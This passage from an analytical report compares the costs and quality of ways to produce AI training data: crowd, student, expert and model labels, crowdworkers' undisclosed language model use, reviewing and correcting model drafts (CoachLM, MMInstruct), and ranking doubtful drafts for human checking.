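| Gemma 3 27B | 84.9 | 66.2 | 97 | 90 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 | – | – |

The source of the labels made almost no difference on the easier task, but on the harder one the expert's labels gave a score six points higher than the crowdworkers' did, and nearly 13 points higher with one smaller model. Crowdworkers often marked too many words or split a phrase into pieces, and a vote among three people who made different mistakes did not always correct these errors.

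Agreement between labels was a poor indicator of their quality. Gemma's repeated labels agreed with each other far more than different people's labels did, yet they did not produce the best fine-tuned model. On the easier task, students agreed less than crowdworkers because two students had misread the guidelines and marked unmentioned topics as neutral. The model trained on the students' labels was still as good as the one trained on the crowdworkers', probably because the other students outvoted those two.

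The study shows a benefit from expertise, but not necessarily from higher pay. Crowdworkers earned £9 an hour and finished within two days. Students received course credit and took several weeks, but their labels were better on the harder task. The expert was a doctoral student who had worked on the original dataset and corrected existing labels, so the study doesn't show what expert labels made from scratch would cost. The expert may also have scored higher because of conventions shared with the people who labelled the test set.

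The study doesn't test whether extra crowd labels could close the gap, because every set had 1,000 sentences. For the easier task, there is little reason to pay for an expert, since Gemma's labels were almost as good. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that running such a model costs at most $0.0025 per sentence. GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about $0.36, close to the price of three crowdworkers.

ANLI offers some evidence for written examples. Its sentences cost about twice as much as SNLI's, and *Dynabench* reports that replacing SNLI and MultiNLI examples with an equal number from ANLI improved the trained models, especially when the training set was small. But the extra money paid for a harder task, not better writers, and the comparison used equal numbers of examples rather than equal spending. Examples written to fool a model can also be too unusual. *Dynabench* cites a question-answering study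 in which training only on such examples made models worse at ordinary questions.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

A team that pays for human writing may get model-written text instead. Veselovsky and colleagues bought summaries on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform in June 2023 and estimated that workers had used language models for 33–46% of them. They trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT, then applied it to the new ones. The range reflects how confident the classifier had to be before a summary counted as model-written. The sample was only 46 summaries, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

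In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task in July 2023 on Prolific, a platform designed for research. They estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. They then gave the task to 720 more workers, asking some not to use language models and making the text harder for some to copy. The estimate was 28% with neither measure, and 16% when a direct request was combined with either showing the text as an image or disabling copy and paste.

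The countermeasures had drawbacks. Among summaries the classifier judged to be human-written, those from workers directly asked not to use a model had 6.2% fewer important keywords. Part of this difference could come from model-written summaries that the classifier missed in the other groups, since such summaries kept more keywords on average. Blocking copy and paste also removes one of the best clues that someone used a model anyway. Asking workers afterwards is unreliable, as only 11 of 31 who had almost certainly used a model admitted it.

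When annotators use a model without disclosing it, each human-written example costs more. If a team pays $1.00 per summary and a model writes a third of them, each human-written summary costs $1.50, even if the team can identify the model-written ones. Reducing the model-written share to 16% lowers that cost to $1.19.

Whether this matters depends on why the team wanted human writing. The model-written summaries contained more of the essential information, so they may not harm a team that only wants good responses, although it could have bought them from a model for a fraction of the price. They were also much more alike than the human ones, so a team paying for variety would get less of it. Instruction data is probably at least as exposed to this problem as summaries are, because chatbots are built to answer prompts.

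### The 2026 survey of researchers

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about crowdworkers' use of language models. They analysed 155 responses collected between August 2025 and March 2026, mostly from people in language processing. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed signs of language model use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed signs, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed them.

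These are percentages of researchers, not of responses, so they can't show whether use has grown since 2023. People who worry about the problem were also more likely to answer. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed model use, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Five of the ten who expected it but took no precautions said they were unsure what to do. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, though neither proves model use. Twenty-five researchers excluded the suspect responses, while six kept them without special treatment. Seven withheld payment, which is hard to justify on such uncertain evidence.

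Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can survive only if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to collect data. They recommend short, engaging tasks, and supervised or laboratory work when a person must write the text. One respondent already preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks, which is closer to how OpenAI collected data for InstructGPT and WebGPT than to open crowdsourcing.

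Few respondents wanted to ban model use completely. Of the 120 who described when it would be acceptable, 14 said never and 61 would allow it in some circumstances, such as correcting grammar. Ten suggested having a model write the draft and paying people to check it.

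## Project reports: human review and correction of drafts

In several projects, a model already writes the drafts and people check them, as those ten respondents suggested. When a reviewer finds a fault, the team can discard the draft or pay to correct it. The better choice depends mostly on the cost of another draft.

### Forms of review

In the simplest review, the reviewer accepts or rejects each draft. If the reviewer scores drafts instead, the team can set its cutoff later, when it knows how much data it needs. Correcting a draft takes longer but keeps the prompt and whatever was sound in the response. Some projects also have a second person check the reviewer's work.

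*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers reviewed one another's writing. They marked spam and guideline breaches, rated messages on five-point scales and ranked competing replies. The software removed a message once several people had marked it as spam, while moderators decided on other breaches. The volunteers gave 461,292 ratings to 161,443 messages, nearly three per message.

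Deleting a message also deleted every reply below it, so several volunteers checked each opening prompt before anyone could answer it. Writers earned points when others ranked their replies highly and lost points for spam, so the ratings also gave them a reason to write carefully.

In a sample of about 75,000 messages, volunteers and moderators removed 4.6% during review. An automatic detector rated the removed messages as more toxic on average than the rest, so the reviewers were catching abuse. Kilcher and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers passed review.

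### What rejection buys

Suppose a share e of drafts is wrong. Reviewers catch a share s of the wrong drafts and mistakenly reject a share w of the sound ones. The kept share is then

k = (1 − e)(1 − w) + e(1 − s),

and the share of the kept set that is still wrong is e(1 − s)/k.

If 30 of every 100 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those without rejecting any good ones, they remove 24 drafts and keep 76. Six of the 76, or about 8%, are still wrong. The table shows results for different levels of reviewer accuracy, using the earlier invented prices of $1.00 per draft and $0.30 per check.

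| Reviewers, per 100 drafts | Kept | Sound drafts kept | Wrong share of kept set | Cost per sound example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 70 | 30% | $1.43 |
| Catch 60% of errors | 82 | 70 | 15% | $1.86 |
| Catch 80% | 76 | 70 | 8% | $1.86 |
| Catch 95% | 71.5 | 70 | 2% | $1.86 |
| Catch 80%, reject 10% of sound drafts | 69 | 63 | 9% | $2.06 |
| Catch 80%, reject 20% of sound drafts | 62 | 56 | 10% | $2.32 |

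Missed errors lower the quality of the set, while wrongful rejections mostly raise its cost. Quality also depends on how many of the drafts were wrong before review. If 55% were wrong, as in the largest of the invented web collections, reviewers who caught 80% of the errors would still leave a set that is 20% wrong.

A second reviewer can recheck either the accepted or the rejected drafts. In the row with 10% wrongful rejections, seven of the 31 rejected drafts are sound. Rechecking all 31 costs $9.30. If the second reviewer made no mistakes, each sound draft recovered would cost $1.33, compared with $2.06 to get one from new drafts.

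Rechecking the 69 accepted drafts costs $20.70. If the second reviewer also catches 80% of errors, the recheck removes about five of the six remaining errors at $4.31 each, compared with $1.25 each for the first check. The second reviewer will probably catch less than 80%, because two people can miss the same subtle mistake, as with repeated labels.

### Auditing a sample first

A team can estimate e by auditing a small sample before it pays for full review. In *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), one of the researchers checked 200 of the examples that GPT-3 had generated. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct in 58%. All three were valid in 54%. With a sample of 200, the true figure could plausibly be between 47% and 61%, and only one person made the judgements.

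The full set had 82,439 examples. Checking them all at $0.30 each would have cost about $24,700, and reviewers who made no mistakes would have kept about 44,500, at a cost of 56 cents per example kept. A team might not need that many, since human ratings of the tuned model almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. Reviewing enough drafts to keep 16,000 valid examples would cost about $8,900.

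Most of the faults were in the outputs, which suggests correcting them. Wang and colleagues had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite every output and trained GPT-3 on the result. The new model did 10% better in human ratings than the one trained on the original outputs. Correcting the data helped at a point where adding more of it barely did. But a model made the corrections, so the experiment doesn't show what human correction would achieve.

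### Correct or replace

Correcting a faulty draft is cheaper than replacing it if the correction costs less than another sound draft. With reviewers who make no mistakes, that price is

(c + r)/(1 − e),

where c is the cost of a draft and r the cost of a check. With 30% of drafts wrong, it is $1.86 when people write the drafts for $1.00 each, but only $0.44 when a model writes them for $0.01. On cost alone, teams should usually discard faulty machine drafts and generate more.

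However, discarding drafts can change what the dataset covers, as it did when the AlpaGasus filter left few coding examples. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to correct drafts instead.

### CoachLM

Liu and colleagues at Huawei sampled 6,000 pairs from Alpaca's 52,000 and gave them to 17 language experts with an average of 11 years' experience. The experts first set aside 1,088 pairs as unsuitable for revision. Of these, 42% lacked usable input; for example, a pair might ask for a title for an article that wasn't included. Another 28% needed specialist knowledge, and the rest were unsafe, required too much rewriting or involved images or sound. All of these pairs, including some of the worst examples, stayed in the training data unrevised.

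The experts revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,912 pairs, or 47%. They scored instructions and responses out of 100 and had to keep revising until a pair reached 95. An unsafe response could score at most 40, and one with a basic flaw, such as a wrong fact, at most 80. The last 20 points were for qualities such as detail and warmth. The experts worked in three units, each with an owner who checked the revised pairs.

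Filtering, revision and quality control took 129 person-days, or about 18 revised pairs per person-day. With eight-hour days, each revised pair took 27 minutes. Even at $15 an hour, low pay for such experienced people, a revised pair would have cost about $6.70. Reviewing all of Alpaca at this rate would take about 1,100 person-days.

Wrong facts, miscalculations and breaches of common sense were the main problem in only 7% of the revised responses. The main change was added detail, explanation or reasoning in 44%, and layout or tone in another 23%. A team that only wanted correct answers could have set a lower standard and finished much sooner.

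Liu and colleagues then trained a model, CoachLM, to turn an original pair into its revised version, and ran it on nearly all of Alpaca. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each version of the data. The table gives win rates against reference answers on four test sets. A judge model scored the comparisons, and a tie counts as half a win. The number in each test set's name is its number of prompts.

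| Training data | CoachLM150 | PandaLM170 | Vicuna80 | Self-Instruct252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 48.0% | 62.6% | 38.8% | 53.8% |
| AlpaGasus selection | 49.7% | 65.9% | 38.1% | 55.6% |
| Alpaca with the experts' revisions | 52.0% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Alpaca revised by CoachLM | 67.7% | 83.5% | 46.9% | 76.0% |

The experts' revisions raised the win rate by one to four points, although they changed only about 4% of the dataset. Each gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the win rate rose on all four tests. The AlpaGasus filter did slightly better than the experts' revisions on two of the tests and worse on the other two. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that this kind of scoring costs about $13 for Alpaca, whereas the experts' revisions took 129 person-days.

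CoachLM's revisions brought much larger gains, but they also lengthened the average response from 44 to 143 words, which may have biased the judge model. Three human reviewers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, saw a smaller difference. They gave the original Alpaca model an average of 58.6 out of 100 and the one trained on CoachLM's revisions 64.3.

Liu and colleagues estimate that experts would have had to revise 7,300 pairs to match CoachLM, which trained on about 700 revised pairs. They conclude that CoachLM needs 9.45% of the human input. This overstates the saving, because the 700 were the pairs with the largest changes, and nobody could identify them until the experts had revised all 2,301. With all 2,301 revisions counted, CoachLM needed about 32%. Liu and colleagues also reached the 7,300 figure by extending a straight line to three times the number of revisions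 that the experts made.

Much of CoachLM's benefit seems to come from the model it is built on. When trained on all the revisions, a version built on ChatGLM2, which was already tuned to follow instructions, led to a win rate of 56.7% on CoachLM150. A version built on the untuned LLaMA led to 49.3%, barely above the 48.0% for unrevised data. CoachLM could also make errors worse. In one case, it treated a made-up claim as fact and expanded on it.

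Huawei later used CoachLM to revise drafts before its annotators saw them. In a batch of about 40,000 pairs, the annotators finished nearly 100 pairs per person-day, up from about 80 in the previous batch. After allowing for the annotators' growing experience, Liu and colleagues estimated that CoachLM raised output by 15–20%. Differences between the two batches could explain some of the gain.

### MMInstruct

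Correction looks much cheaper in *MMInstruct* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a dataset of 973,000 instructions about 161,000 images. GPT-4V described each image, GPT-3.5 wrote questions and answers from the description, and professional annotation teams corrected the results in three or more rounds.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Describing an image, by model | $0.00885 |
| Writing an instruction and answer, by model | $0.0004 |
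| Correcting one by hand | $0.13 |
| Writing one from scratch by hand | $0.84 |
| Whole dataset, drafted by models and corrected by hand | $128,304 |
| Whole dataset, written by hand (estimate) | $817,320 |

Correction therefore cost less than a sixth as much as writing, and it accounted for almost 99% of the $128,304. The researchers report their own prices but not the hours or wages behind them. At $15 an hour, $0.13 pays for 31 seconds, or about ten seconds per round. The annotators either earned much less than $15 an hour or mostly glanced at drafts that needed no change.

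Short checks are plausible for this dataset because many items are yes/no or multiple-choice questions about a picture. Checking a long written response takes more time, so a text project shouldn't plan on $0.13. The ratio between correcting and writing may not apply to text projects either. CoachLM's experts spent 27 minutes per revised pair, compared with the one or two minutes that Ye and colleagues gave crowdworkers to write a short answer.

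### Reviewed data compared with more unreviewed data

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, improved on most of 12 benchmarks when MMInstruct was added to its training data. Liu and colleagues also varied the subjects and types of question but never trained a model on the uncorrected drafts, so the improvement could come entirely from the greater number and variety of examples. Without correction, the dataset would have cost about $1,800, and the full $128,304 would have paid for about 70 times as many images and instructions.

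In the CoachLM project, Liu and colleagues trained on both revised and unrevised data, with the same number of examples in each set. The revised set took 129 more person-days of work. The same labour could have produced about 15,500 new examples at four minutes each, the time Veselovsky and colleagues allowed for a 100-word summary. Nobody knows whether those examples would have improved the model more than the 2,301 revisions did.

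Project reports rarely make this comparison, but a team could afford a small pilot. At the invented prices, $1,300 buys either 1,000 reviewed drafts, of which about 760 are kept, or 1,300 unreviewed ones. The team can train a model on each set.

### Sending people only the doubtful drafts

Random spot checks remove few errors. Reviewers can find more with the same effort if software first ranks the drafts by how likely they are to be wrong.

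Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested such rankings on translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages, giving 46,479 translations. One ranking combined two signals, both put on a common scale:

score = 0.7 · (rarity of the source passage's wording) + 0.3 · (distance from the other models' translations).

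Other rankings used scores from judge models, which were given the Pali and the translation but no human version. The table gives the share of major errors that were in the 20% of translations ranked most doubtful.

| Ranking | All translations (estimate) | Sample of 3,000 | 500 labelled by Metzger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare wording alone | 49% | – | – |
| Rare wording and disagreement | 61% | 71% | – |
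| Judge models similar to the translators | – | 79% | 56% |
| Stronger judge models | – | 95% | 74% |

The 71% comes from a sample that deliberately included many risky translations, and a panel of language models labeled the errors. The 61% is a better estimate for a team ranking a whole dataset. Even 61% may be too high, because the average fell to 55% when Metzger chose the weights on one part of the data and tested them on another. The 500 translations also overrepresent difficult cases. All the figures hold only if a reviewer spots every error in the translations sent for review.

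Judge models worked best when they were stronger than the models that wrote the drafts. A team that already drafts with the best available model has no stronger judge, so its results will probably be closer to those in the third row.

The estimates for the whole dataset also help a team decide when to stop reviewing. About 2.9% of the translations had major errors. A reviewer would read about 11 translations for each major error found in the most doubtful fifth, and about 69 in the remaining four fifths. A team could stop after the first fifth unless a major error does enough harm to justify reading about 69 translations to find one.

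Partial review suits datasets in which errors are rare. If 30% of drafts are wrong, reviewing the top-ranked fifth can catch at most two thirds of the errors, even with a perfect ranking. A team with drafts that poor would do better to improve how it produces them.

Reviewers' judgements can help with that. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used experts' time to improve the labelling instructions instead of correcting individual labels. The task was to sort tutors' remarks in mathematics lessons into 30 categories, such as different teaching moves. Six language models labelled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the instructions, and the researchers measured disagreement on each remark as

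D = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c / log₂ 6,

where p_c is the share of models that chose category c. D is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split evenly between two categories and 1 if they all differ.

Two experts then labelled 60 high-disagreement remarks each and explained their choices, which took each just under three hours. A language model rewrote the instructions using these explanations. With the new instructions, the six models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks, up from 53.4%. With instructions that the same experts had revised by hand over six months, the match rate was 57.8%. When the experts instead edited changes that a model had proposed, the match rate stayed between 52% and 54%.

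The three hours didn't replace the six months, because the experts had already finished that work and knew the task well. The main experiment also had no comparison with randomly chosen remarks, so the experts' written reasons may have mattered more than which remarks they saw. Disagreement among the models also can't reveal mistakes they all share. Still, asking reviewers to write down why they rejected a draft adds little work, and the team can use the reasons to prevent the same fault in later drafts.
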